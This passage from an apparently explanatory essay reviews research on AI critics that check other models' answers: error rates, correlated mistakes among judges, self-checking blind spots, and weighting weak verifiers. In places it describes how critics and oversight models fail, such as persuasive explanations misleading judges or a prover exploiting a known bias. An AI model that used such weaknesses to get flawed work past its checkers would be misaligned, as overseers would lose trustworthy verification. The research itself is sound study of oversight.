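A weak critic can still be useful. Its approval raises the chance that an answer is correct whenever it accepts a larger share of correct drafts than of wrong ones, that is, whenever its two error rates add up to less than 100%. In the example with easy and hard problems, using every first draft would get 50% right, and redrafting with the critic gets 61%.

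In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) simulated an imperfect critic using real answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The critic accepted 25% of wrong answers at random and rejected 5% of correct ones. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the model's first answers were right 46.5% of the time. Redrafting with the critic raised this to 63.1%, but the remaining 36.9% were wrong answers that the critic had accepted. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 90.3%. Real critics are unlikely to make mistakes at random, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

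Meir and colleagues also show that the order of the drafts matters when the budget is limited. A system that stays with each problem until an answer passes can spend most of its budget on a few hard ones. It solves more by trying every problem once before returning to the failures, as in the passes above. With a perfect verifier and a total budget of one attempt per GSM8K problem, this order solved 81% of the problems, against 34% for finishing each problem before starting the next. They proved that it also has an advantage with imperfect verifiers, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

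A model can even gain from checking its own answers. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write many answers, check them and choose one, and it outperformed o1-Preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They found leading models remarkably weak at checking without special prompting, but comparing several answers to the same problem helped locate errors. Setlur et al. (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, found that methods that use a verifier increasingly outperform those that don't as the computing budget grows. Methods that use a verifier could still have a ceiling, since methods without one have limits too.

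How a system uses a critic's scores can matter more than whether it has a critic. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on five collections of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic problems. The proposer was a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the critic, which scored individual steps, had 7 billion. The table gives some of the results and the estimated computation for one problem from the MATH collection.

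| Method | Average accuracy | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 drafts, no critic | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Vote of 5 drafts, weighted by the critic | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Vote of 25 drafts, weighted by the critic | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search on the critic's step scores | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1% | 290.2 |

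Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, so it favors those the critic overrates. It used the most computation in the table and did slightly worse than a single draft. Verifier-guided self-consistency treats the scores as probabilities, so it usually keeps a high-scoring step but sometimes keeps a lower-scoring one. It also considers a second score for the chance of reaching the right answer, and it ends with a majority vote.

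Using the critic to weight a vote of 25 drafts raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points but took more than five times the computation. With about the same computation as the plain vote of 25, the critic could weight a vote of only five drafts, which was less accurate than the plain vote. A critic this much larger than the proposer should therefore be compared with writing more drafts and counting the answers.

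## Whether the critic must know as much as the proposer

A critic's error rates depend on the proposer, though the calculations above treat them as fixed. A critic that catches most of a weak proposer's mistakes may miss most of a strong one's. This matters in practice because developers often want a critic to check work it couldn't have done itself. A smaller critic uses less compute, and when the proposer is the best model available, no stronger model can serve as the critic.

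The claim that a critic must know as much as the proposer has a strict version and a looser one. The strict version is that a critic can judge an answer reliably only if it could have found a correct answer itself. This is false for some problems, such as factoring, where multiplying the proposed factors to check them is much easier than finding them. The looser version is that a critic of fixed ability accepts a larger share of wrong answers as proposers get better. The evidence for the looser version is much stronger. How well either version holds depends a lot on what is wrong with the draft.

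### What each kind of flaw requires

| Flaw | Example | What the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A proof assumes that n is even and later treats it as odd | The whole draft and some logic |
| Wrong calculation | 17 × 24 = 398 | The ability to redo the step, or a calculator |
| Missing case | A proof about all whole numbers covers only the positive ones | A list of everything the answer has to cover |
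| False premise | "A continuous function has a slope at every point" | The relevant fact, or a counterexample |
| Misused citation | A proof applies a theorem about finite groups to an infinite one | The cited source and its conditions |
| Misread question | The draft solves an easier problem than the intended one | What the person asking meant |

A critic can find a contradiction or a wrong calculation in the draft itself, but a false premise may not conflict with anything else there. The claim about continuous functions is false because the graph of |x| has a corner at zero, yet a proof could still reason correctly from the claim. A misused citation can be even harder to spot, because the theorem exists and is true. For example, Aletheia's proof of problem 7 in the first First Proof test used a rule without establishing the condition that the rule requires.

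This split fits the results of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as critics on many kinds of task. Checking improved results more on problems that needed logical or mathematical reasoning, where a critic can redo a calculation, than on those that needed factual recall, where thinking for longer won't supply a fact the critic never learned.

A critic may have enough knowledge to judge an answer but lack the evidence. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 chains of reasoning in which models answered questions about recordings, with each step labelled right or wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong steps misstated what was in the recording, for instance by describing a sound that wasn't there, while only 8.6% were errors of reasoning. Even an expert couldn't reliably catch the misstatements from the text alone. The researchers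 also tested 11 critics that could hear the recordings, and found that skill at answering the questions didn't fully predict skill at criticising the answers. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni was a better critic than the 7-billion-parameter version.

A critic may also misread the question in the same way as the proposer. Schmitt and colleagues say this is why ProofCouncil's critic was unlikely to notice when the system solved an easier problem than the intended one, as it did twice during development.

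### The same critic with weak and strong proposers

The most detailed evidence for the looser version of the claim comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026. The study tested GPT-4o and 14 downloadable models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both proposer and critic, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the critics judged eight of these, half of them correct where possible. A critic received the problem and the solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

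A strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard problems, while a weak model also makes mistakes on easy ones. To compare proposers fairly, the researchers used only problems that every proposer had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution from each proposer per problem. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The critic and the stronger proposer come from the same developer, so shared mistakes could explain part of the drop, but the same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every critic.

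The critic's false acceptance rate was therefore 32% for the weak proposer and 83% for the strong one. Most critics accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and nearly all of those from the strongest proposers. Suppose that half of each proposer's drafts are correct, and that the critic accepts 90% of the weak proposer's correct drafts and all of the strong one's. By the precision formula, 74% of the weak proposer's approved answers are then correct, compared with 55% of the strong proposer's.

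A strong proposer would normally be right more often. If 80% of its drafts are correct, 83% of its approved answers are correct. That is more reliable than the weak proposer's approved answers, but the critic has added only 3 percentage points. Someone who measured only the precision of the approved answers might conclude that the critic was good, even though nearly all of the reliability came from the proposer.

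Zhou and colleagues examined individual cases to see why the strong proposers' errors were harder to catch. Weak proposers often contradicted themselves, while strong proposers tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A better proposer makes fewer errors, and a smaller share of them seem to be the kind that a critic can find without knowing much about the problem.

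In these cases, critics also often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A critic that works this way depends on its own ability to solve the problem. If its answer is wrong, a correct draft looks like a mistake, which may be why critics rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. The share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty, possibly because a critic with a wrong answer will still reject most drafts that have a different wrong answer, though for a bad reason.

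Better solvers were generally better critics, but not on every kind of problem. Zhou and colleagues averaged each critic's success rates on correct and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose almost linearly with the critic's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the score levelled off at around 65%. On hard ordinary-language reasoning problems, the critics did worse than guessing, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones.

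A more capable critic therefore sometimes brought little extra benefit. When the proposer was Qwen2.5-72B, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points at any difficulty level. Checking helped weaker proposers more. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

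These models are old, and newer critics can surely catch many of the errors they missed. But a weaker critic still misses errors that a stronger one finds. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a fairly cheap critic with GPT-5.4 on written solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers examined 17 solutions on which the two disagreed and found GPT-5.4 right on 13. In 10 of those 13 cases, the cheaper critic had accepted a solution that was missing an important step. Most of these solutions used an approach that could plausibly have worked if completed, so it took some judgement to see that the missing step mattered. Errors that both critics missed would not appear in this comparison.

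### A weak point that looked minor

ProofCouncil's failure on problem 8 of First Proof's second test shows that a critic can find the problematic part of a proof and still give the wrong verdict. The critic accepted the proof, but the human referees rejected it because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't support.

In a later investigation, Schmitt and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro, the model behind both the proposer and the critic, information in three stages. With only the submitted proof, it partly identified the critical passage as a weak point but recommended minor revisions. After it saw a human solution to the problem, it recommended major revisions and noted that a substantial part of the argument was missing. After it saw the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the proof had never established its central claim.

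The human solution probably helped by showing how much work the missing part takes. A gap that an expert could fill in two lines looks much the same as one that needs a new idea. To tell them apart, the critic has to know roughly how to fill the gap, which is close to knowing how to solve that part of the problem.

Another possible explanation is that the model simply became harsher, since being shown a different solution and then a set of critical reports also hints that something is wrong. The result comes from one proof and one model, and running the same three stages on a proof that the referees had accepted would help to separate the two explanations.

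### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Some problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, a program that is supposed to run faster than an older one can be hard to write, but anyone can time it. A critic for such problems needs to know what counts as a solution, but not how to find one.

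The advantage depends on what the answer claims. Substitution can confirm a solution but can't reveal a missing one, as Yin's example of the overlooked value of *a* showed. A program that solves the equation itself can reveal a missing solution, but it repeats much of the proposer's work.

General claims are easier to refute than to confirm. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a critic that tested only those values would accept the claim that it always gives a prime. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Almost anyone can check this counterexample, but finding it takes either a long enough search or the idea of looking for values of n that make the expression divisible by 41.

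Many practical tasks have no such evidence. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* pooled the attempts of all the AI agents ranked on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. On 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded, so a critic that always picked a successful attempt would have nearly solved the benchmark. With so many attempts, some of the successes may have been lucky, but a critic would still have had to recognise them.

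### Finding an error and judging an alleged one

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a critic can know much less than the proposer. They wanted a way to test models on mathematics that people can no longer check in full. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one particular step is wrong, and their method relies on this.

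Eight models took part, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and others that were leading models in late 2025. The contest worked like this:

1. Each model wrote a question and its own answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models tried to find faults, and a question went forward only if both it and the answer survived.
2. The other seven models answered the question.
3. The model that had written the question acted as critic. It either accepted an answer or pointed out a specific error.
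4. If it alleged an error, the two models could debate for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then voted, and human judges decided the cases on which the panel wasn't unanimous.

Marro and colleagues compared models' skill at answering with their skill at criticising, using the newer GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key. The table gives the share of each model's answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct and the share of its critiques that GPT-5.4 agreed with.

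| Model | Answers judged correct | Agreement with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% |

Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. If so, GPT-3.5 would be about as good a critic as GPT-5.2, and the results from Zhou and colleagues make that hard to believe.

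The published F1 scores suggest a likely explanation, which is that the agreement figures leave out the errors a critic missed. F1 excludes cases in which the critic and GPT-5.4 both find nothing wrong, while agreement across all verdicts would include them. Without such cases, an agreement rate of *a* gives an F1 of 2*a*/(1 + *a*). This formula gives exactly the published score for GPT-3.5, 0.976, and comes within about 0.001 for the other seven models. Yet the strong models' answers were nearly always correct, so a count of every verdict should have included many cases with nothing to criticise. The figures therefore seem to cover only the errors that critics alleged.

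On that reading, GPT-3.5 was usually right when it objected, but it may still have missed many errors. A critic that read 100 wrong answers and objected to only the 20 most obvious ones would have an agreement rate of 100% but a false acceptance rate of 80%. GPT-3.5 also wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, so in the contest it would have criticised answers to only a few questions, and probably fairly easy ones.

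Another test by Marro and colleagues gives some direct evidence of missed errors. They took pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism, and asked GPT-5.4 whether both could be right. It found 160 of the 3,779 pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The incompatible share was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive criticism as models improve. But the strongest models made few errors to begin with, so there were few for the critics to miss. Two answers that were wrong in the same way would also count as compatible.

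Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a weak model can judge an error once another model has pointed it out. All eight models, including GPT-3.5, mostly agreed with the human judges on the disputed cases. Judging was easier because the judges read the debate and were instructed to treat a concession by the proposer as proof that the critic was right. Yet in one example, GPT-3.5 voted for the proposer even though the proposer had conceded and GPT-3.5's own reasons supported the critic. Replacing the human judges with any of the models also left the final rankings almost unchanged, but that is weak evidence because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results behind the rankings.

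A proposer and critic system must both find errors and judge alleged ones, and these tasks may require very different amounts of knowledge. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody finds a fault, we know only that the answer survived scrutiny.

Computer scientists have studied a stricter arrangement, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. The verifier can rely on the outcome because the chance that a false claim passes has a known limit, whatever the prover does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that a language-model critic can fill the verifier's role only if its chance of passing a false claim is limited in the same way. A good average record isn't enough, since a prover could exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

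### When the critic knows enough and still accepts

A critic may need knowledge to reject a wrong answer, but having that knowledge is not always enough. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, from a workshop at ICLR 2026, found that models from several families were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they tended to miss a small error in an otherwise correct solution.

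This is odd, because a model can always check an answer by solving the problem again. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and the problem has only one right answer. The model could solve the problem from scratch and accept a draft only if the final answers match. It would accept a correct draft 80% of the time. It would also reject a wrong draft at least 80% of the time, since its answer would differ from the draft's whenever the model was right. If the same model scores below 80% as a critic on this problem, it would do better by comparing answers than by reading the draft's reasoning.

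*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) suggests how the reasoning does harm. The paper tested how 14 models that handle images as well as text judged wrong answers with and without an explanation. A plain but plausible explanation lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 12.7 percentage points on average, and explanations written to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points. Ignorance wasn't always the problem, because the judges also accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when no explanation was given. They accepted 36% to 39% of these when a plausible explanation was added, compared with only 10% when the added text gave no support for the answer.

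The downloadable models were the easiest to mislead, with drops of about 20 points. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, presumably because it gave them more to find fault with. Whether a proposer's explanation helps or misleads a critic therefore seems to depend a good deal on the critic.

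### What tools and references can supply

A critic must know what a complete answer has to establish, whether the premises are true, when the cited results apply, and which gaps are serious, but it doesn't need the proposer's skill at finding answers. Tools and references can supply some of this knowledge.

Tools are most useful for claims that a critic can test. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics. Its critics have their own computing tools, so they don't have to rely on the proposer's calculations. The system records its work as entries, each listing the earlier entries it depends on. One critic sees only a single entry and the entries it cites. It restates the claim in its own words, checks whether the cited entries support it, and tries to derive the result another way or test it on special cases. Another critic works backwards from the final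 answer to the original problem, looking for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions. These reviews should catch many wrong calculations and unsupported steps, but the system's developers warn that a review can miss a defect just as the original derivation did.

References can supply facts that the critic lacks. For example, a critic that can open and understand a cited paper can check whether a theorem's conditions hold. Grading criteria specify what a complete answer must contain, but someone who understands the problem still has to write them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that such criteria made models more accurate as critics.

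The right answer is the most obvious reference to give a critic, but it mainly helps the critic check the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested this with 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. The errors were the models' own, not planted by researchers. Physicists and a separate debate between models helped identify the first false step in each flawed solution. Eight models then acted as critics, with either no reference answer, an unverified one, one labelled as certified, or one shown only after they had committed to a verdict.

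In a further experiment with seven of the critics, the researchers kept each solution the same and changed only the answer presented as certified. When that answer agreed with a wrong conclusion, the critics flagged the solution about 66 percentage points less often, and when it contradicted a correct conclusion, they flagged the solution about 58 points more often. All seven critics moved in the same direction. Since only the certified answer had changed, they were largely checking whether the conclusion matched it.

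An answer key can make a critic look better at checking reasoning than it is, because the critic can compare final answers without checking the argument. A wrong key can also mislead the critic. The most revealing test uses solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty argument, since comparing final answers won't expose the fault.

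## When proposer and critic make the same mistakes

A critic may have all the knowledge it needs and still miss the proposer's mistakes, because the two can be wrong in the same way. If both learned from the same text, they may have picked up the same misremembered theorem. If one model plays both roles, a step that looked sound when the model wrote it will probably look sound when the model checks it. A critic's miss rate on errors in general is therefore a poor predictor of its miss rate on a similar proposer's errors.

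The same problem arises when developers add a second critic to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each critic accepts 20% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same drafts, both accept 20%. Between these extremes, the result depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. For two critics with the same miss rate *m*:

share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

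If two critics each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second critic then misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, compared with 20% of all errors.

The table extends this to larger groups that must approve a draft unanimously.

| Critics | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if correlated at 0.5 | Missed by all, if identical |
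|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.4% | 20% |

The correlated figures for three or more critics also assume that each wrong draft has its own chance of fooling a critic, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for such problems. Other assumptions would change the numbers, but even a moderate correlation can make unanimous approval far weaker evidence than it would be if the critics erred independently. This matters for rules like Huang and Yang's, which require one model to approve a proof five times.

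Critics can also make the same mistakes without having anything in common, because some errors are hard to see. Suppose every critic catches the obvious half of all errors and independently misses 40% of the subtle half. Each critic then misses 20% of all errors, and any two critics both miss 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their misses. Anyone measuring the effects of shared training has to allow for this correlation.

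### Models checking their own work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared critics that checked their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. (A family is a series such as Qwen3 that comes in several sizes.) The study covered 37 downloadable models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. It measured a critic's usefulness by its verifier gain:

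verifier gain = precision − the proposer's accuracy

The critic in the earlier examples, which accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, has a gain of 25 percentage points when half the drafts are correct. If it accepted 60% of the wrong drafts because it had written them itself, the gain would fall to 10 points.

Verifier gain uses one round of checking to estimate how much accuracy would improve if the proposer redrafted until the critic accepted. It can overestimate the improvement when problems differ in difficulty. In the earlier example with easy and hard problems, the estimate was 25 points, but redrafting to the end added only 11. Verifier gain is still useful for comparing critics. The researchers tested redrafting with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the improvements well.

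Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after this training, the models became worse at rejecting their own wrong answers and more useful as critics of models from other families.

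The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while drafting. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, older families that gained more from self-checking. The explanation is plausible, since the errors left in a draft would then be the ones that the model's own checks had missed. But a phrase like "wait" doesn't show that the check found anything. The four families also differ in many other ways, and more accurate models have less room to improve.

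Similarity seems to matter even between models from different families. The researchers compared models' solutions using embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers. The critic accepted more of the proposer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

### When both misread the question

During its development, ProofCouncil twice solved an easier problem than the intended one. Its critic was unlikely to notice because it interpreted the question the same way as the proposer. GPT-5.5 Pro played both roles and had also checked beforehand that each problem statement was accurate and complete, so it could have caught the ambiguity then. Schmitt and colleagues report that the mathematicians who reviewed the outputs found no false proof of a problem they had actually posed.

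The solutions aren't public, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a mathematician asks for a formula for the number of patterns of some kind, and means one that is quick to compute. The proposer gives a sum with one term for every possible pattern, which is correct but only restates the definition. A critic that also accepts any correct formula can check every line of the proof and find no errors. A fresh critic won't help if it interprets the question the same way.

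A critic from another model family might read the question differently from the proposer. The critic could also restate the problem before seeing the draft, so that the draft can't influence its interpretation. Neither method is certain to work, and the safest check is to ask the person who posed the problem what they meant.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Using models from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

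The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

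The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for differences in item difficulty. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong far less often, with an error rate of about 0.02%.

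Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people also disagreed about many of the items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on a different task with known correct answers, which was to choose the better of two responses. None of the tasks involved checking a long argument, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ for work such as code review.

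Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference.

### Critics from other families

Kohli's results seem to conflict with the advice to use a critic from another family. The average correlation was about 0.44 for the two pairs of judges from the same family, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

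But the two studies measured different things. Kohli's judges assessed sentences that none of them had written, so the results show whether the judges' errors overlapped. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the critics assessed their own or other models' answers, so a tendency to accept familiar reasoning could also affect the results. A critic from another model family can avoid some of that tendency and still share many of the proposer's mistakes.

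Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found evidence for both effects. They developed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

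They then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

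Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

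These models are mostly from 2024 or earlier, and Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' bias. If the trend has continued, though, there may be fewer independent critics among today's strongest models than there are companies making them. A more capable critic can still be the better choice, since it may make fewer mistakes overall even if a larger share of them match the proposer's.

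Measuring shared errors directly therefore makes more sense than relying on company names. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*. They estimate how often two models should fail on the same question given its difficulty, and look for shared failures beyond that. Shared failures on easy questions count for more, since difficulty is less likely to explain them. A second measure checks whether the models choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would predict. Models with more shared errors tended to approve too many of each other's wrong answers, with correlations of about 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.45 on another.

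### Fresh contexts

A simpler remedy is to have the same model check the work in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests this would help somewhat, because it found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. This "blind spot", measured by comparing performance in the two situations, averaged 64.5% across 14 downloadable models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

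The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors. They used words such as "wait" far more often when responding to someone else's error, and adding such a word after their own error led some of them to correct it. A new conversation could have a similar effect by presenting the draft as someone else's work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing drafts this way for that reason, but doesn't directly measure whether this removes the blind spot.

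A fresh context can't supply missing knowledge or correct a false belief learned in training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the critic received only the problem and the answer, not the conversation that produced it, and self-checking still brought the smallest gains. ProofCouncil's fresh critic did catch the incomplete proof of problem 10, so a fresh context can help with some errors, but it is least likely to help with mistakes the model would repeat on every new attempt.

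### Weighting many weak verifiers

If critics differ in reliability, a system can give more weight to the better ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that does this with very few labelled answers. In the main experiment, it worked as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored every answer. Some were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score responses.
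2. Weaver converted the scores into votes for or against each answer. It dropped verifiers whose share of positive votes was implausibly high or low for the set of questions.
3. It estimated the remaining verifiers' error rates from how often they agreed with one another.
4. It used the votes and error rates to calculate the probability that each answer was correct, and returned the answer with the highest probability.

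The third step is possible because agreement contains information about accuracy. As before, let π be the share of correct answers, and let *a* and *f* be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a verifier accepts. If two verifiers make independent errors, they should both accept this share of all answers:

π*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − π)*f*₁*f*₂

Weaver measures the actual share for every pair of verifiers, estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions, and finds the error rates that best fit the results.

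The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier choosing from the same 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver slightly outperformed a single answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which scored 86.7%. But Weaver needed 100 answers per question and a large group of verifiers. To reduce the computation, the researchers trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate the group's scores, and it kept nearly all of the accuracy. Such a verifier would presumably also learn any mistakes that the group shared.

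Weaver assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. If two verifiers often agree because they share a bias, Weaver may overestimate the accuracy of both. It also counts their evidence twice. Suppose a verifier's approval should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 3. An exact copy of that verifier adds no information, but Weaver would multiply the odds by 9. This may not change which answer ranks first, but the stated probability would be too high.

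The results suggest that the assumption was wrong but still useful. In *Weaver*, a plain-language account of the work, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual verifiers were right only 43% to 62% of the time on a set of PhD-level science questions. When at least 20 verifiers agreed, they were right 91% of the time and wrong together in the other 9%. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples.

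Kohli found much less benefit from weighting. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges. One likely reason is that Kohli's judges had similar error rates in the main test, from 28% to 36%, so favoring the best ones could help only a little. Weaver's verifiers varied much more, and some were bad enough to be worth removing. In one comparison, dropping verifiers with extreme voting patterns raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

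Weaver also had an easier task in one respect than a critic that has to accept or reject a single draft. Weaver only had to rank one correct answer above the wrong ones, while such a critic can't rely on a better draft being available. On about 8% of the questions, none of the 100 answers was correct, but Weaver returned one anyway.

Kuai and colleagues gave more weight to accurate verifiers and less to those whose errors resembled those of the proposer or the other verifiers. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote.

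### Using a different kind of evidence

Running a program gives a critic evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 short programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the available tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

Replacing one vote can change a majority decision only when the judges split 4 to 3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. Using the test result to replace a vote from the majority side in those cases raised overall accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors came from wider majorities, where one vote couldn't change the outcome. Using the test result alone was more accurate, at 87.60%.

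The comparison favors the tests because they came from the same set that defined correctness, so they could never reject a correct program. Still, adding the test result to the panel did not clearly change its number of effective votes, even though it improved the decisions. This number is an average over all the programs, so a benefit that occurs only in close cases may barely affect it.

In one of those cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For *n* greater than 1, it used the correct formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one of them after deriving a different formula incorrectly. The program then passed the tests, which reversed the panel's decision.

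## How the loop reaches a stalemate

A critic that shares the proposer's mistakes accepts too much, but a critic can also reject so much that the loop never produces an accepted answer. From outside, this stalemate can look like progress because the critic keeps raising objections and the proposer keeps revising. Several failures can cause it, and a remedy for one may not fix another.
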